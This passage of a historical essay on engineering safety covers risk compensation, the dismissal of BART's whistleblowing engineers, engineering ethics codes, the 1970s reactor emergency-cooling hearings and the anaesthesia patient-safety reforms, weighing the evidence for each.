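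In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman raised a more basic objection, that drivers in safer cars have less to fear from a crash and so may drive faster or pay less attention, which offsets some of the benefit. He used figures for 1947 to 1965 to estimate how road deaths had varied with income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, then projected what deaths would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the new rules. Engineering studies implied, by his reckoning, that the rules should have cut deaths by about a fifth, but he found hardly any reduction. Fewer people died inside cars than he had projected, but more pedestrians died and there were more crashes.

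Kahane's method can't settle whether belts made people drive worse, because he mostly takes the crashes as they happened and asks who would have survived them. Any extra crashes that resulted would be in his data, but he couldn't attribute them to the belts.

Later studies found a much smaller effect than Peltzman did. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham analysed a longer run of national figures and found that the lives saved inside cars far outnumbered any additional deaths outside them. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav published a study of state seat belt laws. They found that higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and did not significantly raise deaths among anyone else, though it saved fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. In 2007 Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that NASCAR drivers took more risks as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

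Some drivers probably do respond in this way, but they probably don't cancel out the gain, as Peltzman claimed they did. The official totals probably overstate somewhat what the law achieved, but a campaign that began with a book would still have had a very large effect if the law accounted for only a fraction of the 860,000.

### The BART engineers

In 1971 Nader convened a Conference on Professional Responsibility for whistleblowers, people who report a danger or wrongdoing in their own organisation to somebody able to act on it. Until then, the word had suggested a snitch. Arthur Miller, a law professor, explained to the conference how little legal protection whistleblowers had. Nader credits the meeting with starting a change. In 1978 Congress created a board to hear complaints of retaliation from federal employees, which was too late to help three engineers in California.

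The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was a new railway around San Francisco Bay. Its planners wanted computers to drive the trains at up to 80 miles an hour and as little as 90 seconds apart. BART left the engineering to a consortium of three firms. In 1967 Westinghouse Electric won a $26 million contract for the automatic train control, although it had no prototype and nobody had tested its design.

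In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger describes how three BART employees tried to raise the alarm. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had spent ten months working with the Westinghouse group. From 1969 he wrote his superiors five memos. In one, he predicted that once the whole system was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. He also thought neither BART nor the consortium was set up to oversee the work. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, sent similar memos and got vague replies and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, complained about poor supervision of the installation and testing, and about opening dates he considered unrealistic.

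Late in 1971 they went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Helix gave the board a report and then took the dispute to the newspapers. Gordon Friedlander, who covered BART for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported that Hjortsvang had thought going public was the worst thing Helix could do. In February 1972 the board heard both sides at a public meeting and backed its managers by ten votes to two, or eight to two in one account. The managers worked out who had talked to Helix. At the start of March they told the three to resign or be fired, and fired them when they refused. The managers gave no written reasons, though Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused the three of disloyalty.

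BART carried its first passengers on 11 September 1972. Three weeks later, a train approaching Fremont, at the end of the line, sped up when it should have slowed down, ran past the station and crashed, injuring several people. The equipment on the train had misread a speed command. Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* (1973) traces the error to a crystal oscillator in the automatic speed control, a component that keeps a circuit running at a steady frequency. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* attributes it to a short circuit in a transistor. Both may be describing the same failure, since an oscillator circuit normally contains a transistor.

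Unger regards the crash as proof that the three were right, though he does not credit any of them with predicting this particular fault. Analysts had come close in a 1971 hazard analysis, which warned that equipment on the train could produce a higher speed command than intended, but the consortium had not followed this up by the time of the accident. That fits Hjortsvang's complaint about oversight, because nobody had both the job and the authority to make sure a known danger was dealt with. BART was also under political pressure to open, since it was already about three years late, and it began carrying passengers before any car had been through complete tests of the train control.

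BART redesigned its train control, a change it attributes to the Fremont accident. Investigators had also found that the equipment for detecting trains could become dangerous if several circuits failed together. BART installed a $1.3 million backup, though Westinghouse continued to call it unnecessary, according to IEEE Spectrum. The safety staff had been a small group in the operations department, whose managers were under pressure to get trains running. After several moves, the group became an independent department in 1975.

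Railway engineers had long relied on "fail-safe" design, in which a broken part is supposed to stop the train, but at Fremont a broken part had made the train go faster. In 1973 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, recommended that transit agencies abandon the fail-safe concept and analyse the whole system for hazards instead. It also asked the federal government to withhold grants until a transit agency had submitted a safety plan. The board had already recommended such plans in June 1971, more than a year before the crash.

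The engineers' warnings may have had more effect than the firings suggest. Bruder had telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers before he was fired. The society's local chapter investigated, and in June 1972, months before the Fremont crash, the society sent the state Senate a report on BART. The legislature's own study started from that report and found serious mismanagement, though it did not mention the three men. The warnings had achieved almost nothing inside BART until the society took them to politicians, and the crash then made them much harder to ignore.

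In November 1972 some of the society's officers, including the president who had taken Bruder's call, accused the local chapter of unethical conduct. They relied on a rule against criticising other engineers, much like the ones ASCE had adopted in 1914. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter for protecting the public. But the society soon dropped out of the case, apparently because members who worked for the consortium's firms objected.

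The three engineers sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief in the case. Its lawyers took no position on the facts but argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term that he will protect public safety, and that an employer who fires him for doing so breaks the contract.

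If the court had agreed, employers would have had a legal reason to tolerate engineers who followed their code of ethics. But the three engineers accepted a settlement from BART, reportedly $75,000, before the court ruled on the argument, so the brief set no precedent. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely telling management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. IEEE Spectrum credits the brief with bringing about the settlement, which may be partly true. Unger says that lawyers have used the brief's arguments in later cases.

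### The paramount clause

Unger argued in 1973 that the three had only done what the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) asked of its members. Under its code an engineer "will regard his duty to the public welfare as paramount" and must notify the proper authority of dangers he observes. This rule is known as the paramount clause, and is now usually worded as a duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

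NSPE therefore had a version of the "paramount" clause by 1973. NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* records that the society adopted its first formal code in 1964, but does not date the clause. The Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body whose model code many societies copied, adopted the modern wording in 1974. ASCE followed in 1976, Hoke writes, 62 years after its first code. In its 1974 code, IEEE asked members to protect the public's safety, health and welfare, but it did not use the word "paramount" until 2017. The BART case gave these reforms some momentum, at least within IEEE, where Unger's committee campaigned over it, but it can't have been the origin of the clause because NSPE already had a version.

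Public authorities were removing other parts of the codes at the same time. In the 1970s ASCE had to drop its rules against competing on price because the Justice Department considered them a breach of antitrust law. NSPE defended a similar rule before the Supreme Court, arguing that competition over fees would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public (NSPE, 2026). This argument also protected engineers' income, as Watt's warnings about high-pressure steam had protected his. The court rejected NSPE's defence in 1978.

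The codes differed over what an engineer must do when a manager overrules him on safety. *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics*, compiled by NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, compares them. ASCE and ASME required the engineer to tell his client or employer what might happen. The chemical engineers' institute added that he should "consider further disclosure, if warranted". NSPE required him to notify "such other authority as may be appropriate". It also told members to withdraw from a project if the client insisted on plans that broke engineering standards, which is close to what Leverich proposed in 1877.

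Schwartz (2017), in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, admits that the phrase "appropriate authorities" is vague and gives an engineer little idea whom to call. He adds that an engineer who has reported a danger to these authorities has generally done his duty, even if they do nothing. The rule is reasonable for someone with a family to support, but it means that a hazard can remain even when everyone complies with the code.

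A larger weakness is that the codes rarely bind employers. A society can discipline its members and a state board can suspend a licence, but the manager who overrules an engineer may be neither a member nor licensed. Many states also exempt manufacturers' engineers from licensing, and some codes are only guidance, with no penalties. NSPE has added a note to its code explaining that only real persons perform professional services, so the duties fall on individuals whatever kind of company they work for. BART's managers broke no rule that applied to them when they fired three people for acting on the paramount clause.

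In 1978 IEEE tried to make up for some of this by setting up a committee that could discipline members and support those whose employers punished them for following the code. That year it backed Virginia Edgerton, who had been fired after trying to stop a new police dispatch system from degrading New York's 911 service. It later backed Salvador Castro, who lost his job after finding a design defect in his company's infant incubators. IEEE ended this support in 1998. IEEE Spectrum's account of these years comes from Walter Elden, who belongs to a group of volunteers trying to restore that support.

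### Whether codes change conduct

A code of ethics that can't restrain employers might still help by changing engineers' own decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, most of them over 40.

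Each participant imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven situations, based partly on questions programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The topics included collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and reporting a problem.

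The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the eleven situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and reduced a car's pollution only during them. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software to evade tests, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

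The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. Each group had only about fifty professionals, so it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points on any one question. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so McNamara and colleagues were testing what the ACM code adds to a general appeal to behave well. They measured what people said they would do after a few minutes with a document, which is different from how people act when they belong to a profession that can take away their licence. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no effect. Nobody seems to have repeated the ACM experiment with a larger sample.

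Still, the result is what one would expect if codes mainly help engineers who have already decided to object. The BART engineers were worried about the train control without any prompting from a code. They needed someone to listen to their concerns and, later, legal help.

McNamara and colleagues did find better answers among students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. Nineteen students brought it up when the researchers asked whether any of the situations reminded them of the news. None of the nineteen had been willing to write the test-evading software, and the difference from the other students was statistically significant. Engineers may learn more from news coverage of a disgraced company than from a list of principles. But the researchers had not assigned the news story at random, and students who follow such stories may have been more careful to begin with. A simple way to test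 this would be to show the story to half the participants in a new experiment.

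## Nuclear reactors and anaesthesia, 1971 to 1995

In early 1972, while BART was dismissing its three engineers, engineers working for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were testifying at a public hearing that their employer's safety rules might not work. They had this opportunity, which the BART engineers lacked, because a few outsiders had pushed the AEC into holding the hearing and had learned enough about reactors to know what to ask. The AEC fought these outsiders for two years. A decade later, Americans heard on a television programme that anaesthetists were killing thousands of patients, and the leaders of that profession mostly agreed that they had a problem.

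### Cooling a reactor after a pipe break

The core of a power reactor contains about a hundred tons of uranium fuel, sealed inside tens of thousands of thin metal tubes called cladding. Water under high pressure flows between the tubes and carries off heat, which keeps the cladding at about 600°F. If a large pipe breaks, most of the water escapes as steam. The chain reaction stops because it needs water to slow the neutrons, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep giving off heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power. Emergency pumps and tanks have to get fresh water to the core within a minute or so.

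The cladding is a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam at very high temperatures. The reaction produces more heat, along with hydrogen that can explode, and makes the metal brittle. Brittle tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them, and water can't flow through a heap of fragments as easily as it does between upright rods. If cooling fails completely, the fuel melts.

Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building to hold in whatever a damaged core released. This changed in 1966, according to the official history of the period by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's licensing work. A committee of outside experts advising the AEC realised that a molten core from one of the new, larger reactors might get through the containment, and drafted a strongly worded letter about it. The AEC's commissioners asked the committee to hold the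 letter back, partly for fear of "misunderstanding by the public", and it agreed.

Reactor safety now depended on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Yet the AEC cut its yearly spending on safety research for ordinary reactors from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Federal budgets were tight, and the commission cared more about the breeder, an advanced reactor that would make more fuel than it burned. Manufacturers told the AEC that their designs were safe enough without further large research programmes.

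In November and December 1970, a contractor in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. Its engineers heated a model core nine inches long with electricity, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam blocked the coolant's path, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. Computer programs had not predicted this. The model was crude, with one cooling loop where a real plant has two to four, so water had fewer ways around the break. The tests were therefore weak evidence of what a real reactor would do, but they showed that the programs used to license real reactors could be badly wrong.

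Other researchers were heating fuel rods at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Manufacturers had said the cladding would swell by no more than 60% in an accident and stay intact up to 2,700°F. The Oak Ridge team found that the cladding could swell by more than 100%, which might close the gaps the water had to pass through. It also became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F.

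The AEC tried to keep both sets of results to itself and at first didn't even tell the congressional committee that oversaw it. Meanwhile the contractor had taken the Idaho test rig apart, and eight of the twelve people supporting this research were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. *The Washington Post* broke the story on 26 May 1971. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, then asked the White House budget office to restore the research money on "a crash basis" and got $2 million. In June, before its task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim limits that emergency cooling systems had to meet.

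### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, read about the Idaho tests while comparing the costs of different kinds of power station. He wanted to oppose the licence for a reactor near Boston and had joined the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969. Its main technical expert was Henry Kendall, a particle physicist who later admitted that he was at first unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of American reactor. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account written soon after the hearings, describes what they did next.

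In November 1971 they visited Oak Ridge to check whether they were reading its data correctly. They were, and were surprised to find that the laboratory's scientists shared most of their doubts. The next month, a licensing board in New York declined to rely on the interim limits for the Indian Point 2 reactor. To avoid repeating the argument over every new plant, the AEC called a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

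According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the AEC staffed the hearing board with its own employees. The AEC's regulators, four reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities faced sixty citizens' groups, which had UCS as their technical arm. The citizens' groups could not compel anyone to testify or hand over papers, but their lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the commission released a stack of internal memos.

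The memos showed that two of the AEC's specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had rejected the whole approach weeks before the interim limits came out. They had written that nobody could predict the systems' performance confidently enough to license reactors. On the stand, Colmar called the limits "a triumph of hope over reason". Cherry asked whether any member of the AEC's task force could not personally support its testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. The chairman disagreed with Lauben, but when Cherry asked which of the two understood that part of the problem better, he said Lauben did.

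Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose cladding experiments the AEC had stopped funding, said that many of his colleagues had similar reservations, and when challenged he read out twenty-eight names. Curtis Haire, the manager of the Idaho safety programme, testified that AEC headquarters had edited his laboratory's reports to remove discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. He thought headquarters wanted to avoid answering questions from the public.

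Ford was most successful when he questioned Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC and controlled the safety research budget. Shaw insisted that he had written his testimony alone and that no important data were missing, but he could not name one document he had consulted.

A lawyer for the manufacturer Westinghouse asked whether anyone knew more about emergency cooling than Ford and Kendall. Kendall answered that the Oak Ridge people knew more than he did, and that their trouble was that "they are not heard". UCS helped them to be heard, though it ran no experiments and found no new fault. Its members read the reports, won the confidence of the people who had written them, and questioned those people in a setting where they had to answer. UCS members could do this because they didn't work for the AEC.

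Rosen and Haire, who worked in the nuclear programme, suffered professionally for what they said about safety. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post early in January 1972, and he later left. Haire lost his job as safety manager after testifying, though his company denied any connection. An AEC lawyer mistakenly gave Ford papers that included a list of hints for witnesses, one of which was "Never disagree with established policy."

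In autumn 1972, while the hearing was still under way, the AEC told its licensing boards to ignore the cooling question and go ahead with seventeen new plants. Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued the following year. They argued, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973), that the commission had abused its discretion by licensing twenty plants on the basis of the interim limits. The suit did not shut the plants down.

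UCS had more success in changing how safety research was organised. In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw, who left within weeks. The trade press reported researchers in Idaho "dancing in the streets". Congress then split the AEC, and in January 1975 the NRC took over the regulation of nuclear power but not its promotion. Congress was also reorganising energy policy for other reasons, but the hearings had given it a long record of what could go wrong when one agency both regulated and promoted nuclear power.

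### The limits of 1973

The commissioners issued final rules on 28 December 1973. All the manufacturers except General Electric had asked for limits weaker than the interim ones, while Kendall and Ford wanted no more licences issued until there was better evidence.

| For a calculated accident | Interim limits, June 1971 | Final limits, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point of the cladding | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
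| Oxidation at any one spot | No number; the cladding must cool before it turns brittle | 17% of its thickness |
| Cladding that reacts with water or steam, in the whole core | 1% | 1%, written as a limit on hydrogen |

The final rules also required that the core keep a shape that water could cool, and that cooling continue for as long as the fuel needed it.

Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic. The 100-degree cut looks small, but it was better justified than the interim figure, and the justification came from the laboratory whose experts the AEC had ignored. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) uses the hearing records to trace where the numbers came from. At Oak Ridge, the researcher Hobson had heated cladding tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into short rings and squeezed the rings until they broke. Hot steam turns the outside of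 the metal into oxide. A second brittle layer, full of oxygen, forms beneath the oxide, and only the innermost layer can still bend.

Above about 275°F, cladding rings kept some ability to bend if the two brittle layers together made up no more than 44% of the wall. Regulators turned that into a limit that was easier to calculate, 17% of the cladding converted to oxide. But six samples that had spent only two minutes at 2,400°F all broke without bending, even though the inner layer still made up more than 65% of their wall. The inner metal becomes brittle when it dissolves more than about 0.7% oxygen by weight, which it can do at 2,400°F but not at 2,200°F. The interim limit of 2,300°F therefore had no good evidence behind it, as UCS and Oak Ridge had both argued.

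### Whether the critics were right

UCS had written in 1971 that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" after a large pipe break. The AEC had planned to test emergency cooling properly by breaking a pipe on a small working reactor in Idaho, with nuclear tests starting in 1971. After redesigns, budget cuts and trouble with the contractor, the first nuclear test took place in December 1978.

The results were reassuring. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) reports that the cladding stayed well below the licensing temperature limit in every large-break test, even when operators deliberately weakened the emergency cooling. Only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break. In most tests, water still moving through the core in the first seconds cooled the fuel sharply, which nobody had foreseen. Some doubt remains about whether the results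 apply to commercial plants, because the reactor produced only 50 megawatts of heat, a small fraction of a commercial plant's output.

These tests are strong evidence against the prediction that the systems would fail, but they support the critics' narrower point that the computer programs could not be trusted. Even in 1989, newer programs reproduced the early cooling poorly. The programs' errors turned out to be in the safe direction, but the AEC could not have known that in 1971.

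Later tests supported the limits for new fuel. Chung and Garde (1979) found them conservative for cladding suddenly cooled by water, and later tests on rods held rigidly in place gave the same result. But cladding absorbs hydrogen during years in a reactor, and Hache and Chung report that above roughly 700 parts per million of hydrogen, it can turn brittle after less than 17% oxidation. Neither the AEC nor its critics seem to have appreciated this in 1973, because tests until then had used fresh cladding. The NRC began sponsoring research on the question in the mid-1990s, and its *Cladding Embrittlement During Postulated Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* attributes most of the effect of long use to hydrogen absorbed in normal operation. The NRC has since proposed new limits that take hydrogen into account, but in July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core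 cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* still gave 2,200°F and 17%.

So the limits were probably stricter than necessary for the accident debated in 1972 and too loose for some old fuel, which was not part of that debate. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis*, published in March 2026, points out that both limits were indirect ways of ensuring that the core kept a shape that water can cool. The regulators had also written that aim into the rules as a separate requirement, to guard against failures they had not foreseen.

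The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 matched neither side's account. A relief valve stuck open, and the reactor lost water slowly, without a large pipe breaking. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and turned the flow down, and about half the core melted. The containment held and little radioactivity escaped, whereas UCS had described lethal effects up to 75 miles downwind from a major release. But the AEC had treated a meltdown as extremely unlikely, and one had happened after only about two decades of commercial nuclear power. Both sides had concentrated on the largest possible break and paid much less attention to small leaks and confused operators.

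### The General Electric engineers and the dissent channel

On 2 February 1976 three managers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in California and said publicly that nuclear power was too dangerous. Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor had about fifty years of combined experience in the business. They testified to Congress that month and campaigned for a California ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear plants. Their opponents pointed out that all three belonged to Creative Initiative, a spiritual movement that supported the measure. Voters rejected the measure in June by about two to one, but the state legislature had just passed milder laws, including one that blocked new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

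Bridenbaugh had the most specific complaint. He had been managing a review of the Mark I, a compact reactor containment that General Electric had sold to many utilities. In an accident, pipes carry the steam into a large ring-shaped tank of water, which condenses it and keeps the pressure down. By 1975 the company's tests for a later model had shown that the rush of air and steam would throw the water upward and shake the tank with forces the Mark I's designers had not calculated. Bridenbaugh wanted the plants to shut down until someone worked out whether the tanks would survive.

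The NRC acknowledged the problem and let the plants keep running with a smaller safety margin while the owners studied it. Over the next several years the owners strengthened the tanks and their supports. Bridenbaugh was right about the defect, but no accident happened before the repairs to show whether he was also right about shutting down. The company and the utilities knew about the forces before he left, so the resignations were not the only reason for the repairs, but they made the work harder to put off. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 had Mark I containments, but those failed after the plant lost power and cooling, which is a different weakness.

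Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer, resigned within days of the General Electric three, saying that the new agency was suppressing its staff's concerns as the old one had. In 1978 Congress made it illegal to punish nuclear workers for reporting safety violations. In 1980 the NRC adopted a formal procedure that lets employees record a technical disagreement, which it calls a "differing professional opinion", and have it reviewed by someone other than the manager concerned. In the later version of the procedure, a panel of three examines the employee's written objection, and a senior official makes a decision that the employee can appeal. The panel includes someone from a list the employee proposes. NASA later set up its own dissent channel.

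Rosen and Colmar could have used a written procedure for dissent in 1971. Their memo went no further than the task force until Cherry's threat of a lawsuit forced its release. Such a procedure requires someone to answer an objection, but the answer still comes from inside the agency and may well be a rejection. In later surveys at the NRC, some employees who had filed dissents said that doing so had hurt their careers. There is little evidence on whether the procedure has made reactors safer, because accidents prevented by a change in a review can't be counted.

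### Anaesthetists study their own mistakes

Anaesthetists already had research on preventable errors to draw on when their critics arrived. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, had borrowed aviation's critical incident technique, in which researchers ask people to describe errors that caused harm or could have. For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), his team interviewed 47 anaesthetists at one teaching hospital and collected 359 preventable incidents. They sorted the details into 23 categories and looked for patterns.

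Human error was the main factor in 82% of the incidents, and outright equipment failure in 14%. Typical cases were a breathing hose that came loose, a gas control turned the wrong way and one syringe mistaken for another. Cooper's team found that badly designed equipment, haste, unfamiliar machines and poor communication had contributed to many of the errors, so they did not conclude that anaesthetists should simply be more careful. *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies* praises the work for giving clinicians findings they could act on, after twenty years of studies that mostly counted deaths.

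Cooper, Newbower and Kitz (1984), in *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management*, extended the method to 139 interviews and more than a thousand incidents, and proposed ways to detect errors before they did harm. At least a third of the incidents Cooper's group studied involved mistakes by people who were paying full attention, according to APSF's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*. This matters because the profession had usually blamed accidents on a lack of vigilance. Because the method depends on what people remember and are willing to admit, it can show how accidents happen but not how often.

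On 22 April 1982 the ABC programme *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep", which warned that 6,000 Americans a year would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia. The figure was a guess, because nobody had a reliable national count. Americans had roughly 20 million anaesthetics a year, so the rate would be about one death or case of brain damage in 3,300.

Ellison Pierce, a Boston anaesthetist about to become president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, chose not to attack the number and used the alarm to persuade the society to set up a committee on patient safety. He had been collecting notes on anaesthetic accidents for twenty years, and the teenage daughter of friends had died while having her wisdom teeth out because the breathing tube had gone into the wrong passage. In 1984 he, Cooper and Richard Kitz, Cooper's head of department, held an international meeting in Boston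 on preventable deaths, and in 1985 the society helped found the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). Doctors, nurses, equipment makers and insurers sat on the foundation's board, and it paid for research and sent a free newsletter to the people who gave anaesthetics.

Like Rosen and Colmar at the AEC, Pierce and Cooper had been worried for years without outside prompting. The television programme gave them an audience among colleagues who had been less interested. Pierce had a much easier task than the dissenters in the AEC. He was asking hospitals to buy monitors that cost a few thousand dollars each, while Rosen and Colmar were casting doubt on plants worth billions, which their own agency had approved and their superiors wanted to see running. An anaesthetist who ignored the problem might also have to watch a patient die from it, but nobody at the AEC had ever seen a large pipe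 break.

### Detecting a failed airway

During many operations, drugs paralyse the patient's muscles, so a machine has to breathe for them through a tube in the windpipe. The gullet opens just behind the windpipe, and a tube that slips into the gullet sends oxygen to the stomach. The chest may still rise, and the anaesthetist may hear what seem to be breath sounds. Without oxygen, the brain begins to suffer permanent damage within minutes.

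Measuring carbon dioxide reveals when a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe, because exhaled gas contains about 5% carbon dioxide and the stomach normally holds almost none. A capnograph shines infrared light, which carbon dioxide absorbs, through the gas coming back up the tube. The reading rises and falls with each breath if the tube is in the windpipe, but drops to nearly zero within about six breaths if it is in the gullet, even if the stomach held a little carbon dioxide at first. The test can mislead when the heart has stopped, because blood then brings hardly any carbon dioxide to the lungs.

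A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood by sending red and infrared light through a fingertip. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less red light and more infrared than oxygen-poor blood, so the ratio between the two shows how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The device uses only the part of the signal that varies with the heartbeat, which separates arterial blood from skin, bone and veins. It detects almost any failure of the oxygen supply, including a loose hose or an empty cylinder, but is slow to detect a misplaced breathing tube. Patients usually breathe pure oxygen before the tube goes in, and that reserve can keep the reading normal for several minutes.

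Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1985 and published them in 1986. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and watch breathing and circulation continuously. The machine needed alarms for a disconnected hose and for low oxygen in the gas supply. The standards encouraged the use of both new monitors but did not yet require them. Some doctors disliked being told how to practise, or feared that lawyers would use the standards against them. The national society nevertheless adopted similar rules in October 1986. By 1991 it required pulse oximetry during anaesthesia and a carbon dioxide check after inserting a tube.

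### How far deaths fell

John Eichhorn, who had led the work on the Harvard standards, published the results in 1989. He counted severe accidents caused by anaesthesia alone among fairly healthy patients at the nine hospitals.

| Period | Anaesthetics | Severe accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1976 to June 1985 | 757,000 | 10 | 5 |
| July 1985 to June 1988 | 244,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rate fell from about one accident in 76,000 anaesthetics to one in 244,000. Most of the eleven patients had come to harm because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough air, the failure the standards were meant to catch. But with only eleven accidents, the fall could be due to chance. If the risk had not changed, there would still be about one chance in five that no more than one of them would happen in the later period. Pulse oximeters were also spreading through the hospitals in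 those years, so even a real improvement can't be credited to the written rules alone.

In 1993 Jakob Moller and colleagues published a randomised trial of the oximeter that covered 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark, about half of them monitored with the device. Anaesthetists who had an oximeter detected low oxygen during operations in 7.9% of patients, against 0.4% without it. They also changed patients' treatment more often, and fewer of their patients showed signs that the heart was short of oxygen. But about 10% of patients in each group had complications after surgery, and the number of deaths in hospital was also about equal. Moller's team thought anaesthesia might have contributed to seven deaths, which were split almost evenly between the groups.

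The largest trial of the oximeter, the profession's favourite device, found no clear benefit to patients. But it was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent rare catastrophes, the benefit their supporters cared most about. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000 and the oximeter halves that, a trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Moller's trial had about 10,000 in each. The result does make it unlikely that oximeters prevent a large share of ordinary complications, such as chest infections. Hardly anyone would now agree to a larger trial in which half the patients were not monitored with an oximeter.

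The best-known claim about the reform is that deaths fell from about one in 5,000 anaesthetics to one in 200,000 or 300,000. The US Institute of Medicine repeated a version of it in *To Err Is Human* (1999), and anaesthesia became the standard example of how to make medicine safer. In 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse objected that the two rates measured different things. Eichhorn's five deaths in about a million patients come to one in 200,000, but he had left out the sickest patients and counted only deaths during the operation that were caused by anaesthesia alone. Older studies with higher rates had included sick patients and deaths to which anaesthesia only contributed. Lagasse looked at all surgical patients in his own hospitals in the 1990s and found about one anaesthesia-related death in 13,000. Cooper and a colleague replied that the improvement was real even if nobody could measure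 it well.

Much of the fall in deaths came before the reforms, according to the broadest evidence. In 2012 Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues combined 87 studies from many countries and found that deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell from 357 per million anaesthetics before 1970 to 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, and then to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. The first drop probably owed more to better drugs, training and intensive care than to Harvard's standards. The monitors and the safety campaign could have contributed to the later drop, of about a third, alongside other advances. If so, that is a real achievement, but much smaller than a fortyfold fall.

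### What insurers did

Anaesthetists had a financial reason to listen to Pierce. In the early 1980s they were about 3% of the doctors covered by Harvard's malpractice insurer but accounted for about 12% of its payouts. The insurer encouraged the hospitals to write the standards, and other insurers later gave discounts to anaesthetists who used the new monitors.

Insurers also had information nobody else had. From 1985 the national society persuaded them to open their files on settled claims to a team led from the University of Washington. In 1989 the team's reviewers judged that better monitoring, mostly pulse oximetry combined with carbon dioxide measurement, would have prevented 346 of 1,097 injuries. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes an accident look easier to prevent than it was. Claims also leave out patients who never sued. But the files brought together hundreds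 of disasters of a kind that a single hospital might see once in a decade, and they showed the same failures of breathing that Cooper had heard about in his interviews.

Between 1985 and 2005, anaesthetists' average premiums fell by more than a third after inflation. That suggests insurers expected to pay out less, though court awards, changes in the law and competition between insurers also affect premiums.

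Reactor owners faced much weaker pressure of this kind. Private insurers would not take on the full risk of a nuclear accident, so in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 Congress capped total liability at $560 million, with the government at first covering all but $60 million. A utility that ran its reactor at lower power lost money every day, while most of the cost of a catastrophe would have fallen on other people. Nuclear insurers inspected plants, as boiler insurers had done a century earlier, but they had no record of meltdowns to show them which precautions worked, whereas anaesthetists' insurers had a thousand closed files to learn from.

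## Software faults and disclosure deadlines, from 1985

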